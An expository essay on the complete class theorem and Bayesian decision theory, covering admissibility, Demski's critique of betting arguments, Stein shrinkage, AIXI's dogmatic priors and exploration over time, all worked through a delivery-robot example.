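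A prior determines which rule is best given those trade-offs. Compared with taking the road, following the sensor gains 3.2 if the bridge is open and loses 1.2 if it is closed. If the prior probability that the bridge is open is p, following the sensor is better than taking the road when 3.2p > 1.2(1 − p), or p > 3/11. Compared with taking the bridge, following the sensor loses 0.8 if the bridge is open and gains 4.8 if it is closed, so it is better when p < 6/7. The coin toss is never optimal because following the sensor has an expected utility at least 1.2 higher for every p.

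### Why randomizing matters

An agent that maximizes expected utility never needs to randomize. The expected utility of a mixture is an average over the rules in it, so the best of those rules does at least as well. The theorem still has to allow mixtures, because without them dominance rules out too few options. Abram Demski's essay *Complete Class* (2018) gives the example of three acts worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in two states. Neither of the other acts dominates the first, but an even mixture of them does, since it has an expected worth of 5.5 in each state.

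Neither of the other acts dominates the first, since each is worth only 1 in one of the states. But no prior makes the first act optimal. If the first state has probability p, the other two acts are worth 10 − 9p and 1 + 9p, and the larger of these is always at least 5.5, while the first act is worth 2. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the other two averages 5.5 in each state, which dominates (2, 2). Any mixture that gives each of them a probability of at least 1/9 also dominates it.

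*Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* proves that with finitely many acts and observations, every randomized rule is a mixture of deterministic ones. For instance, a robot that tosses a coin after each sensor reading is in effect picking one of its four deterministic rules at random, and the average of their points is (8, 3). The points the robot can reach therefore fill a parallelogram with the four deterministic rules at the corners and the coin toss at the center. The undominated points lie on the two edges that connect following the sensor to always taking the road and to always taking the bridge.

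### The theorem and its proof

Suppose there are finitely many states, observations and acts, each state determines the probability of every observation, and rules may randomize. Let d(a | o) be the probability with which rule d chooses act a after observation o. The average utility of d in state s is

U(s, d) = Σ P(o | s) × d(a | o) × u(s, a), summed over all observations o and acts a.

By the finite complete class theorem, a rule is then admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some full-support prior, and every inadmissible rule is dominated by some admissible rule. *Statistical Decision Theory* (Rougier, 2017) and *Statistical Inference* (Shaw, 2019) both give the first half in this form, with losses in place of utilities.

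A Bayes-optimal rule is admissible if every state has a positive probability. Suppose d maximizes Σ P(s) × U(s, d), with every P(s) above zero, and some rule e dominates d. Then e has at least as much utility as d in every state and more in at least one. Because that state has a positive probability, e has the higher expected utility, which contradicts the assumption that d is optimal.

The step from admissible to Bayes-optimal has to find a prior for a rule that may never have had one. The proof is geometric:

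1. Let R be the set of points that the agent's rules can reach. R is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, because the agent can mix any two rules.
2. Take an admissible rule, with point v. Let Q be the set of all points that would dominate v if some rule reached them. With two states, Q is the region above and to the right of v. Q is also convex, and it shares no point with R, because v is undominated.
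3. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface (a line, if there are two states) can separate any two convex sets that do not overlap. So there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, not all zero, and a number c such that the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ is at most c for every point x in R and at least c for every point x in Q.
4. No weight is negative. If w₁ were negative, we could move far enough along the first axis within Q to push the sum below c.
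5. Q has points as close to v as we like, so the sum at v is at least c. Since v is also in R, the sum there is exactly c, and no rule reaches a higher one. Dividing each weight by their total gives numbers that add up to 1. These are a prior, and the rule maximizes expected utility for it.

For the robot that follows the sensor, Q is the region above and to the right of (9.2, 4.8), and many lines fit between that region and the parallelogram. The slope of each line is the rate at which the robot would give up utility on closed days for utility on open ones. The steepest line runs along the edge toward the bridge and falls 6 units for each unit to the right, which corresponds to odds of 6 to 1 on "open", or a probability of 6/7. The shallowest runs along the edge toward the road and falls 3/8 of a unit for each unit to the right, which corresponds to odds of 3 to 8, or a probability of 3/11.

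Chaganty (1986), in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory*, notes that the step from admissible to Bayes-optimal requires no condition on the set of reachable points if there are finitely many states. The claim that for every inadmissible rule, some admissible rule dominates it requires more, chiefly that the set contain its upper edge. Otherwise the agent might keep improving a rule slightly forever without reaching an undominated one. The set contains this edge if there are finitely many acts and observations.

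### When the prior contains a zero

The proof rules out negative weights, but a weight can still be zero. Suppose the robot could also charge across the bridge without slowing down at the barrier, which is worth 10 if the bridge is open and −5 if it is closed. If the robot gives "open" a probability of exactly 1, the reckless crossing ties with the ordinary one at 10, the highest expected utility available, so it is Bayes-optimal for that prior even though the ordinary crossing dominates it. At any probability below 1, the ordinary crossing is strictly better. The theorem therefore guarantees admissibility only for full-support priors. If a designer sets the probability of a state to zero, the agent has no reason to behave well in that state, and under Bayes' theorem no later observation can raise the probability.

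Demski wrongly claimed in the original version of his essay that the hyperplane always gives an admissible rule a full-support prior. A commenter replied with a counterexample, a forecasting game in which the agent announces a probability q that a coin will land heads. The agent loses (1 − q)² if the coin lands heads and q² if it lands tails. (The comment swaps the two formulas.) Announcing 0 is admissible, because every other announcement does worse if the coin lands tails. But an agent that gives heads a probability p above 0 does best to announce p, so announcing 0 is optimal only for a prior that gives heads probability 0. Demski conceded that he had assumed a strict inequality where the separation theorem gives only a weak one, and he edited the essay. He still suspected that the original claim held for finite sets of acts.

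He was right about that. In the forecasting game, raising q from 0 to 0.01 reduces the loss by 0.0199 if the coin lands heads and increases it by 0.0001 if it lands tails, a ratio of 199 to 1. This ratio grows without limit as the step shrinks, so however little weight the agent gives to heads, some small step is worth taking. With finitely many acts and observations, the ratio is bounded because the set of reachable points has finitely many corners, so a small enough positive weight does not change the agent's choice.

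*A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) states the general result for games. In a finite two-player game, a strategy is a best response to some opponent who plays every one of their strategies with positive probability exactly when no mixed strategy weakly dominates it. Here the opponent is nature, and its strategies are the states. *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) uses a version for several opponents, in which the player's belief may have to treat their choices as correlated. If the robot is unsure about two bridges, the theorem therefore gives a prior over the four combinations of open and closed, in which the bridges may be correlated.

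The edited theorem in Demski's post has the opposite fault. It equates admissible rules with rules that are Bayes-optimal for some prior, even if that prior lacks full support. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) does the same. Taken literally, both versions make the reckless crossing admissible.

### Demski's case against betting arguments

The best-known arguments for having coherent probabilities are that an agent without them can be exploited. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. If the robot would pay 0.7 for a ticket worth 1 if the bridge is open, and 0.5 for a ticket worth 1 if it is closed, a bookmaker can sell it both tickets for 1.2 and pay back only 1. In a money pump, an agent with circular preferences similarly loses money by paying a little for each swap.

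Demski grants that imaginary bets are useful for working out what one believes, but he thinks that, as justifications, they concern the wrong decisions. The robot has a parcel to deliver and may never be offered a bet. An agent that cares only about consequences has no reason to change its real choices to match what it would do in a hypothetical betting game. Believing something is also different from being willing to bet on it, and a money pump works only on an agent that doesn't notice it is being exploited.

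The complete class theorem compares the agent's rule with other rules it could follow in the decision it actually faces. A critic can offer a better rule to a robot that tosses a coin, and so doesn't need to take money from it.

This advantage over betting arguments has limits. Rougier warns that an admissible rule need not dominate a given inadmissible one. If the robot gave up its coin for the road, it would get 6 instead of 8 on open days. A helpful critic has to find a rule that does dominate the coin toss, which can be hard when there are many rules. Dominance also depends on possibilities that may never occur. A robot that crosses an open bridge gets 10, and the case against its rule rests entirely on what would have happened if the bridge had been closed. Demski's argument therefore applies only to an agent that already cares how its rule would do in states other than the actual one.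 This is a much weaker assumption than the existence of a bookmaker, but the actual consequences alone do not justify it.

### Assumed utilities and probabilities

The complete class theorem assumes that the agent has utilities and averages them over known chances. The figure of 9.2 is an expected utility over the sensor's errors, and the case against the act worth (2, 2) treats a coin toss between 1 and 10 as worth 5.5. This gives someone who prefers a certain 2 to that toss no reason to change their mind. So for an agent that already accepts expected utility for known chances, the theorem extends it to unknown ones.

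Demski tries to remove these assumptions one at a time. To avoid assuming how reliable the sensor is, he includes its errors in the description of the states. The robot then has four states, one for each combination of bridge and reading. He points out that the agent can still describe everything it could before, but in the robot's case the theorem no longer excludes any rule. Suppose the two states in which the bridge is open each have probability 0.3, and the two in which it is closed each have probability 0.2. The probability of "open" is then 0.6 whatever the sensor reads, so the bridge and the road tie at 6. Every rule is optimal for this full-support prior, including the coin toss and going against the sensor, so none is dominated. The coin toss could be ruled out before only because the sensor was known to be right 80% of the time. A learning agent has to find such things out, and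 admissibility can rule out just as little when the agent considers a very large class of models.

For the utilities, Demski uses John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, which derives a utility function from preferences over lotteries with known odds. He applies it separately within each state and sketches how weaker axioms could suffice. Under independence, the most disputed axiom, an agent that prefers A to B must also prefer a lottery that yields A on heads and C on tails to one that yields B on heads and C on tails. If the states record how the coin falls, this already follows from dominance, since the first lottery is better on heads and the same on tails.

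That works only if the value of a result on heads doesn't depend on what the result on tails would have been. People who make Allais's choices to avoid regret may well deny this, so the dispute over the sure-thing principle also applies to the complete class theorem. Demski also drops the continuity axiom, which rules out infinite differences in value, and accepts that some utilities may then be infinite.

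### Weights that need not be beliefs

The proof uses only the fact that each rule has a utility in each state, so it would work equally well if the states were not things the agent is uncertain about. Demski illustrates this by replacing the states with people. Suppose the robot serves two customers, and a plan is worth 9.2 to one and 4.8 to the other. A plan is now admissible if no other plan is better for one customer without being worse for the other. Economists call such a plan Pareto-efficient. The same hyperplane gives each customer a weight, and the plan maximizes the weighted sum of their utilities. This is very similar to a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi that is often used to defend utilitarianism. The limits of 3/11 and 6/7 now apply to the first customer's weight, which does not represent anyone's probability.

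Demski calls the resemblance "an amusing mathematical pun" and warns that the two kinds of weight need not be the same. The resemblance still makes it harder to read the original weights as beliefs. Suppose a designer multiplies every utility on closed days by 10, because deliveries matter more then. Comparisons within each state stay the same, so the same rules are admissible. But following the sensor is now optimal when the weight on "open" is between 15/19 and 60/61, instead of between 3/11 and 6/7. As with the two robots that made identical choices despite having different probabilities, we cannot use the choice of rule to separate how probable a state is from how much is at stake in it.

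The way the weights change with evidence also doesn't show whether they measure belief or influence over the robot. Demski describes a result of Andrew Critch's about plans that serve people with different beliefs. Suppose two people own the robot and start with equal weight. One gives "open" a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. Under a Pareto-efficient plan, if the bridge turns out to be open, the first owner's weight rises to 0.8. This weight measures the owner's influence over the robot, but the arithmetic is the same as when the robot had two models of the bridge and its confidence in the first rose from 0.5 to 0.8.

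A defender can reply that the ambiguity disappears once the utilities are on one scale for all states. If a fast delivery is worth 10 on any day, the weight on "open" can only reflect how far the robot takes that possibility into account, which is close to what many people mean by a degree of belief. This is a fair reply for an agent whose designer wrote down its utilities in advance, but it helps less when someone has to infer the utilities from the agent's choices.

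### A prior found after the fact

Suppose a robot picks the rule with the largest product of its two utilities. The product is 44.16 for following the sensor, 36 for the road and 0 for the bridge, so the robot follows the sensor. This choice is optimal for every prior from 3/11 to 6/7, even though the robot used no probabilities to make it. A commenter on Demski's post made this objection using Nash bargaining, a method of dividing gains that maximizes such a product. The commenter wrote that the weights rationalize the result but did not generate it, and Demski largely agreed.

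DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Winning isn't enough*, apply the objection to dominance arguments in general. In their view, these arguments show only that an agent should behave as if it had some prior and utility function. The arguments don't prescribe a decision procedure, and the prior that fits the agent's behavior may have nothing to do with the beliefs it endorses. An agent could use a set of priors to decide which plans are permissible, choose among those plans on other grounds, and still avoid sure losses. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, finds that people who follow Wald's approach can have preferences that conflict with expected utility theory and yet always choose as if they maximized expected utility. This holds even for the minimax rule, which ranks options by their worst outcomes.

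The objection is most serious for an agent that does have beliefs. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the bridge is open and takes the road anyway. By its own probabilities, it has given up an expected value of 9.5 for one of 6. The road is still admissible, because no other rule yields 6 on a closed day. So the robot can ignore its own probabilities without choosing a dominated rule, but the normative claim was that it ought to use them.

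When a rule covers many choices, a single prior has to fit them all. Suppose the robot is also offered a side bet that adds 1 if the bridge is open and subtracts 4 if it is closed. Taking the road and accepting the bet are each admissible alone, but the first is optimal for priors up to 3/11 and the second for priors of 0.8 or more. Together they yield (7, 2). The robot would have done better in both states by following the sensor and declining the bet, which yields (9.2, 4.8). So a robot can't safely act on a different prior in each choice, and the more choices its rule covers, the fewer priors will fit. But this argument doesn't rule out a robot that believes the bridge is open with probability 0.95 and consistently acts as if the probability were 0.2.

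Another answer is practical. As Rougier observes, an agent that picks a full-support prior and maximizes expected utility cannot end up with a dominated rule, while an agent that uses some other method has to check that its rule isn't dominated. DiGiovanni and Clifton allow that this simplicity may count in favor of the Bayesian method. But then the case for it rests on simplicity as well as dominance, and someone who finds the principles behind another method more compelling could reasonably choose that one.

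An agent that accepts the Bayesian method still has to find a prior. Van Rooyen treats picking an admissible rule as equivalent to picking a prior, so the robot still faces the question it began with. Demski replies that the theorem only has to show that the agent needs some prior. He says other considerations push realistic agents toward priors spread widely over the possibilities. He makes the same point about Harsanyi's theorem, which gives each person some weight, while equal weights require a separate argument.

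DiGiovanni and Clifton give as an example of such a consideration Occam's razor, which assigns less weight to hypotheses with more basic entities or more complicated laws. They argue that no record of success can justify a principle like this. The past success of simple hypotheses is evidence that they will keep succeeding only if we already give less weight to the hypothesis that they will succeed until tomorrow and then stop.

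## Extend the dominance result to infinitely many worlds

The finite complete class theorem covers problems with finitely many states, such as whether a bridge is open or closed. A robot that learns also has to estimate quantities with infinitely many possible values, such as how long a crossing will take, and each value is a separate state. With infinitely many states, some admissible rules are not Bayes-optimal for any prior, so the general claim has to include limits of Bayes-optimal rules.

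### A good rule that no prior supports

Suppose the robot has to report how many minutes longer or shorter than usual today's crossing will take. The true figure, θ, can be any real number. The robot gets one reading, X, which is normally distributed with mean θ and variance 1. The penalty for reporting a is (a − θ)². Statisticians call a rule's average penalty in a given state its risk.

The obvious rule is to report X, which has a risk of 1 whatever θ is. A robot whose prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance v instead minimizes its expected penalty by reporting X × v/(1 + v). It reports half of X when v = 1 and 99% of X when v = 99. As v grows, the rule approaches reporting X.

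No proper prior, meaning one whose probabilities add up to 1, makes reporting X optimal. Reporting a fraction c of the reading has a risk of c² + (1 − c)²θ². If the prior average of θ² is m, the choice c = m/(1 + m) brings the expected penalty down to m/(1 + m), which is less than 1. So whatever its prior, the robot would expect to do better by shrinking the reading a little. (This argument needs m to be finite, but the conclusion also holds for priors with heavier tails.)

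Even so, no rule dominates reporting X. Suppose some rule did. Risk changes smoothly with θ in this problem, so the rule's risk would be below 1 by some fixed amount over an interval of values. Under a normal prior with a large variance v, the probability of this interval is roughly proportional to 1/√v, so the rule's expected penalty would be below 1 by at least a fixed multiple of 1/√v. But the best possible rule for that prior has an expected penalty of v/(1 + v), which is below 1 by only 1/(1 + v). For large enough v, the supposed rule would therefore have a lower expected penalty than the best possible rule, which is a contradiction.

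### A limit can be a bad rule

Now suppose the robot has to estimate the crossing times of ten bridges from one reading each, and the penalty is the sum of the ten squared errors. Reporting the readings as the estimates has a risk of 10. According to *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage* (2012), statisticians had firmly conjectured that this rule was admissible for any number of quantities. Stein proved in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal* (1956) that it is inadmissible for three or more quantities.

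In 1961 James and Stein gave an explicit rule that does better. It multiplies every reading by 1 − (p − 2)/S, where p is the number of quantities and S is the sum of the squared readings. Its risk is

p − (p − 2)² × (the average of 1/S),

which is below p in every state. If all the true values are zero, the average of 1/S is 1/(p − 2), so the risk is 2 however many quantities there are. The risks for ten bridges are as follows.

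| Each true value | Report the readings | Halve the readings | James–Stein rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 | 9.3 |

Halving the readings is admissible, since it is Bayes-optimal for a normal prior with variance 1, but it does badly if the true values are far from zero. The James–Stein rule avoids this by using the readings to set the amount of shrinkage. A robot that knew the prior variance v would multiply its readings by 1 − 1/(1 + v), and (p − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + v). The total error falls on average even if the ten bridges are unrelated, but the error for one unusual bridge can rise, so a robot that cares about a single bridge has no reason to switch.

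Reporting all ten readings is still the limit of Bayes-optimal rules as v grows. Each of these rules is admissible, but the James–Stein rule dominates their limit. In d dimensions, the best rule for variance v improves on reporting the readings by d/(1 + v), while the probability of any fixed region shrinks like 1/v^(d/2). With three or more dimensions, the probability shrinks faster than the improvement, so there is no contradiction and the earlier proof fails.

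In two dimensions both quantities shrink at the rate 1/v, so normal priors do not show that reporting both readings is admissible, although *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) states that they do. Reporting both readings is still admissible. *Admissible Predictive Density Estimation* (Brown, George and Xu, 2008) describes priors that do show this in two dimensions, with density that falls with the logarithm of the distance from zero.

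So with infinitely many states, every admissible rule in estimation problems like this one is a limit of Bayes-optimal rules, but such a limit may be dominated. Stein's result still gives Bayesians some support, because with five or more quantities, some proper priors yield rules that dominate reporting the readings, as Brown and colleagues point out. A robot that reports the readings could therefore do better by adopting one of those priors.

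The James–Stein rule is also inadmissible. When S is below p − 2, its multiplier is negative and reverses the sign of every estimate. *Some notes on improving upon the James-Stein estimator* describes a version that dominates the rule by setting the multiplier to zero in those cases. Statisticians are still looking for other improvements, and *A new perspective on dominating the James-Stein estimator* (2025) seeks conditions under which one holds in every dimension at once.

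### Four ways to restore the link

Wald solved this by restricting the problem. If the set of states is compact (for numbers, this means bounded and including its endpoints) and every rule's risk is continuous, then every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal. Duanmu and Roy prove a version in which a rule is Bayes-optimal exactly when no other rule beats it by a fixed margin in every state. The robot could meet these conditions by ruling out deviations of more than 1,000 minutes. Reporting X would then be inadmissible, because replacing any reading above 1,000 with 1,000 would do better. But someone has to know the bound in advance, and a robot with a wrong bound cannot learn that the bound is wrong.

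In an example adapted from Duanmu and Roy, a rule is admissible even though no proper prior leads to it. Suppose a bridge has some chance of failing each day, and a robot knows only that this chance is above zero. The robot watches for one day, then estimates the chance and is penalized by the squared error. Always reporting zero is admissible, because any other rule sometimes reports a positive number and does worse if the true chance is small enough. But no proper prior leads to a report of zero, because the best estimate under a prior is an average of the possible chances, which are all positive. Since the set of possible chances excludes its endpoint, zero, dominance cannot rule out reporting that the bridge will never fail, even though the robot knows it could.

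Using an improper prior allows the unknown value to range over the whole unbounded line. A flat prior, for example, gives every interval a weight equal to its length, so the total weight is infinite and the weights are not probabilities. If the robot applies Bayes' theorem anyway, it gets a normal posterior with mean X and variance 1, for which reporting X is optimal. Duanmu and Roy list theorems, beginning with one by Jerome Sacks, under which every admissible rule in problems of this kind is optimal for some proper or improper prior.

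With a flat prior, the robot's judgments are inconsistent with one another. Whatever the true values of the ten bridges are, the sum of the squared readings is on average 10 higher than the sum of the squared true values. But whatever its readings, the robot concludes that the true sum is on average 10 higher than the sum from the readings. It moves its estimate of that sum in the wrong direction, which gives some idea of why the James–Stein rule can improve on it. Other improper priors can do better. In ten dimensions, a prior with weight inversely proportional to the eighth power of the distance from zero yields a rule that dominates reporting the readings. So a designer who chooses a flat prior to assume as little as possible can end up with a dominated rule, especially if the agent learns many quantities at once.

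A third approach uses finitely additive probabilities, which Savage's theorem also permits. *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2019) allows them both as priors and for randomizing. Assuming only that the penalty has a lower bound, it proves that every decision problem has a smallest complete class, whose rules are all admissible and Bayes-optimal.

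The new kind of randomization adds boundary points that the set of reachable points may lack. In the paper's example, a forecaster receives an extra penalty for any forecast on the wrong side of 1/2. A forecaster who randomizes between numbers just above and just below 1/2 can keep improving by moving both closer to 1/2, but the penalty jumps at 1/2 itself. A finitely additive randomization can pick a number that is above 1/2 but, for any positive distance, within that distance of 1/2 with probability 1.

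These probabilities make averages unreliable. Suppose M and N are positive integers, and every value of each is equally likely whatever the other is. Given any value of M, N is larger with probability 1, because only finitely many integers are not larger than M. By the same reasoning, M is larger with probability 1 given any value of N. The probability that N is larger therefore depends on which number the agent averages over first. Statisticians call this failure nonconglomerability. It is a serious problem for expected utility, which is an average over both states and observations. Such a prior also doesn't guarantee admissibility. If it places all its probability beyond every finite distance, reporting the ten readings unchanged is optimal, because the advantage of the James–Stein rule shrinks to zero as distance grows.

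The last approach allows a prior to include infinitesimal weights, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) proves that if the agent can mix its rules, a rule is admissible exactly when it is Bayes-optimal, among the ordinary rules, for some prior that gives every state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, weight. The result doesn't require compactness or continuity. In the enlarged number system, certain infinite sets obey the same laws as finite ones. The proof places all the states inside such a set and applies the finite theorem there.

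This is the closest match to the finite result, but the proof shows only that a suitable prior exists, not how to find one in general. The priors can also be strange as beliefs. To justify reporting X for one bridge, Duanmu and Roy use a normal prior with infinite variance. A robot that believed this prior would be almost certain, before taking its reading, that the crossing time was off by more than any finite number of minutes. The repairs restore the mathematical link between admissible rules and priors but make it harder to regard those priors as the agent's beliefs.

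### All computable worlds at once

The examples so far assume that the agent already knows a lot, such as how accurate a reading is. An agent without this knowledge could consider every world that a computer program can describe. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent introduced in 2000, does this. Each environment it considers specifies the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given everything the agent has done and seen. AIXI gives an environment a prior weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and those in the distant future count for less. No computer can run AIXI, but it is a useful test of the dominance argument because it leaves out so few possibilities.

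Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means it is admissible when the states are environments. Leike and Hutter later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that every other policy is Pareto optimal too.

For any two policies, the proof builds a world where the one that seemed worse does better. In the two-state example, following the sensor dominated going against it. But AIXI's class also includes a world where the sensor reads "open" on the first day, and a robot that takes the road that day gets a reward of 1 every day afterward, while a robot that takes the bridge gets nothing. This world is in the class because a short program can describe it, storing only one reading and one action. Going against the sensor does better in this world, so following the sensor no longer dominates going against it.

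The same construction works for any two policies that behave differently. Leike and Hutter add that the worlds it requires have only finitely many internal states, so the problem also arises in much smaller classes. A designer who widens the model class to ensure it contains the true world also adds worlds in which bad policies do well. For a learning agent, the dominance argument's two most important premises are that the class is rich enough and that policies can be usefully compared across it. Satisfying the first therefore makes the second harder to satisfy.

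### A prior that prevents learning

A Bayesian can reply that such worlds are absurd and deserve very little weight. That may be right, but the justification then depends entirely on the prior, and full support (giving every environment some weight) is not enough. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that has full support and still makes the agent stick to that policy.

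For the policy "always use the road", Leike and Hutter's construction starts with any of AIXI's usual priors and adds one world. This world behaves exactly as the prior predicts for as long as the robot uses the road, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the robot takes the bridge once. The construction gives this world a weight of 1/2 and multiplies the original prior by ε/2, for a small ε. With ε = 0.01, the added world has about 99% of the total weight. If utilities are scaled so that the road is worth 0.6 a day and an open bridge is worth 1, trying the bridge is then worth at most 0.0099, so the robot stays on the road as long as it expects the road to be worth more than 0.01.

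Experience does not correct this. While the robot uses the road, the punishing world makes the same predictions as the original prior, so every observation supports both equally and the weight stays at 99%. Even if the bridge is open every day for years, the robot never finds out that the bridge is better. This happens although its model class contains the true world, its prior has full support, it updates by Bayes' theorem and it maximizes expected utility.

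Prediction alone does not have this problem. If an agent only has to predict a computable sequence of bits, changing the programming language that defines program length changes its total number of errors by at most a constant. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it took. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, but it does not in general learn to predict the value of actions it never takes.

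Other priors fail in other ways. If the robot cares only about its first m actions, a prior can scramble those actions with an unknown key, so that none has a predictable effect and every policy is equally good. The dogmatic prior is also not specific to AIXI's construction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends it to mixtures that are not themselves in the model class, by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes any departure from the chosen policy.

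Ergodic Markov decision processes are an important exception. In these worlds, the agent can observe the current state and can always get back to any state, so no mistake is permanent. An agent that looks further and further ahead eventually does as well as possible. Much of the danger therefore comes from worlds where one action can do irreversible harm. The real world is like that in some respects, so a designer can't leave such worlds out.

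### Criteria beyond dominance

The usual proposal is to favor simple worlds, as AIXI's 2^(−K) weights do, but simplicity depends on the programming language. A dogmatic prior also gives more weight to shorter programs, in a language that makes the punishing world's program short. Requiring that programs translate easily between this language and an ordinary one would not exclude every dogmatic prior. For ε = 0.01, Leike and Hutter's bound on the extra code for translating out of the ordinary language is only 7 bits, and the code for the reverse direction is short if the policy is as simple as "always use the road". The requirement also assumes that someone has already chosen the ordinary language. Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by ranking languages according to how easily they simulate each other, but found that no stable ranking of the kind he wanted exists.

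Recent work still relies on simplicity. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as part of the world, and gives simple universes more prior weight. It proves that an agent's predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among those the agent considers. The proof covers only predictions of what actually happens, so it doesn't show that an action the agent never tries would have been worse.

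A performance guarantee can limit an agent's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for its actual world. On the original scale, a robot that always takes the road loses 4 a day if the bridge is always open. One that tries both routes and then settles on the better one loses almost nothing per day in the long run. A limit on regret can therefore exclude the dogmatic robot, which dominance cannot. But no policy has low regret in every computable world. For example, one world could give endless reward for turning left on the first day and nothing for turning right, and another could do the reverse. Any policy, even one that tosses a coin, loses at least half of the possible reward in at least one of them.

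A more modest requirement is that the agent eventually do as well as possible from whatever situation it is in. Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no policy can guarantee this at every sufficiently late step in all computable environments. Lattimore's BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with extra exploration, meets a weaker version in which the average shortfall over time goes to zero, whatever its prior. Leike and Hutter call this weaker version the only nontrivial optimality notion left on their list, but doubt that it is a good one. BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A robot could also meet the requirement by driving into the river on the first day, because no policy could do better from then on.

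## Extend the justification to choices made over time

BayesExp explores because its designer added exploration to a Bayesian agent. But an agent that maximizes expected utility over several days already has some reason to explore, since what it learns today can improve its choice tomorrow.

### A whole policy as one act

Suppose the delivery robot has one parcel to carry today and another tomorrow. The bridge is either open on both days or closed on both, and the robot can find out which only by trying it. The robot has six deterministic policies. Adding the utilities of the two days gives these totals.

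| Policy | Open both days | Closed both days | Expected utility at a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, then bridge again only if it was open | 20 | 6 | 13 |
| Road on both days | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Road, then bridge | 16 | 6 | 11 |
| Bridge, then road | 16 | 6 | 11 |
| Bridge on both days | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Bridge, then bridge again only if it was closed | 16 | 0 | 8 |

If only today mattered, the robot would take the road, which has an expected utility of 6, against 5 for the bridge. Over two days, it does better to try the bridge first. This lowers today's expected utility by 1 but raises tomorrow's from 6 to 8, because the robot will then know which route is better.

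If the bridge is open with probability p, trying it first is worth 20p + 6(1 − p), which exceeds 12 when p is above 3/7, or about 0.43. The threshold was 0.6 for a single day. It is 3/(2n + 3) over n days, so a robot with a hundred days ahead should try the bridge even if there is only a 2% chance that it is open.

Savage's theorem covers this without change. A policy is an act, and its consequence in each state is now a record of both days, such as "no delivery today, slow delivery tomorrow". The state already determines what the robot would observe under each policy, so the observations need no separate treatment. But the robot has more acts to rank. Three possible results a day give nine two-day records, and assigning one record to each of the two states gives 9 × 9 = 81 acts, of which the robot can perform six.

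The complete class theorem also applies to policies, since each policy still has a utility in each state and the robot can still mix policies. The policy at the top of the table dominates the last four. So if the robot is ever going to try the bridge, it should do so on the first day, whatever its prior.

Neither theorem determines how to value a record of two days. Adding the daily utilities would be wrong if, for example, the customer canceled tomorrow's order after a failed delivery today.

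A robot that is unsure how its world works can treat each candidate model as a state. In the two earlier models, the bridge is open on 80% and 20% of days respectively, each day independent of the last. Under the first model, the policy at the top of the table averages 8 today and 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6 tomorrow, for a total of 15.6. Under the second, it averages 2 + 5.2 = 7.2. With a weight of 0.5 on each model, trying the bridge is worth 11.4, less than the 12 for the road. One trial is less informative here, since finding the bridge open raises the probability that it will be open tomorrow only to 0.68. With four days ahead, the best policy that starts with the bridge is worth 24.52, against 24 for the road. Both theorems still apply when the robot learns among known models, because it is still comparing finitely many policies across finitely many states.

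### When a trial cannot be undone

Exploring is worthwhile in these examples because the robot can go back to the road. Suppose instead that if the robot drives onto a closed bridge, it falls into the river and never delivers anything again. Over n days, trying the bridge is then worth 10np and taking the road is worth 6n. The threshold is again 0.6, however long the robot expects to work, because extra days increase the gain from finding the bridge open and the loss from an accident in the same proportion.

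The robot can still learn in safer ways, such as reading its sensor before it sets out. If it uses one reading to choose on both days, the gain over always taking the road rises from 1 to 2.

These sums depend on how likely the robot thinks the accident is. If it underestimates that probability, it cannot learn from its mistake, because it gets no second chance. If it overestimates it, it never crosses the river and never finds out that it was wrong, like the robot with the dogmatic prior. Expected utility theory weighs a permanent loss correctly given the agent's probabilities, but it does not protect the agent when those probabilities are wrong.

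### Why keeping to the plan requires Bayes' theorem

Treating a policy as one act assumes that the robot will carry it out, but the robot can choose again tomorrow. An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each later point, it carries out the plan it judged best at the start. Hanany and Klibanoff, in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating. They note that an agent that responds to news by adopting new probabilities is dynamically consistent only if those probabilities are the Bayesian ones, except after news to which it had assigned zero probability.

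The sensor example shows why. Before the robot looks, "bridge open and reading 'open'" has probability 0.4, and "bridge closed and reading 'open'" has probability 0.1. Suppose the alternative to the bridge has a guaranteed value v. In the robot's plan for the reading "open", the bridge contributes 0.4 × 10 = 4 to expected utility and the alternative contributes 0.5v, so the best plan is to take the bridge whenever v is below 8. After the reading comes up "open", the robot adopts a new probability q that the bridge is open, and takes the bridge whenever v is below 10q. The plan and the later choice agree for every v only if q = 0.8, which is the value Bayes' theorem gives. A robot that updated only to 0.7 would abandon its plan if the alternative were worth 7.5.

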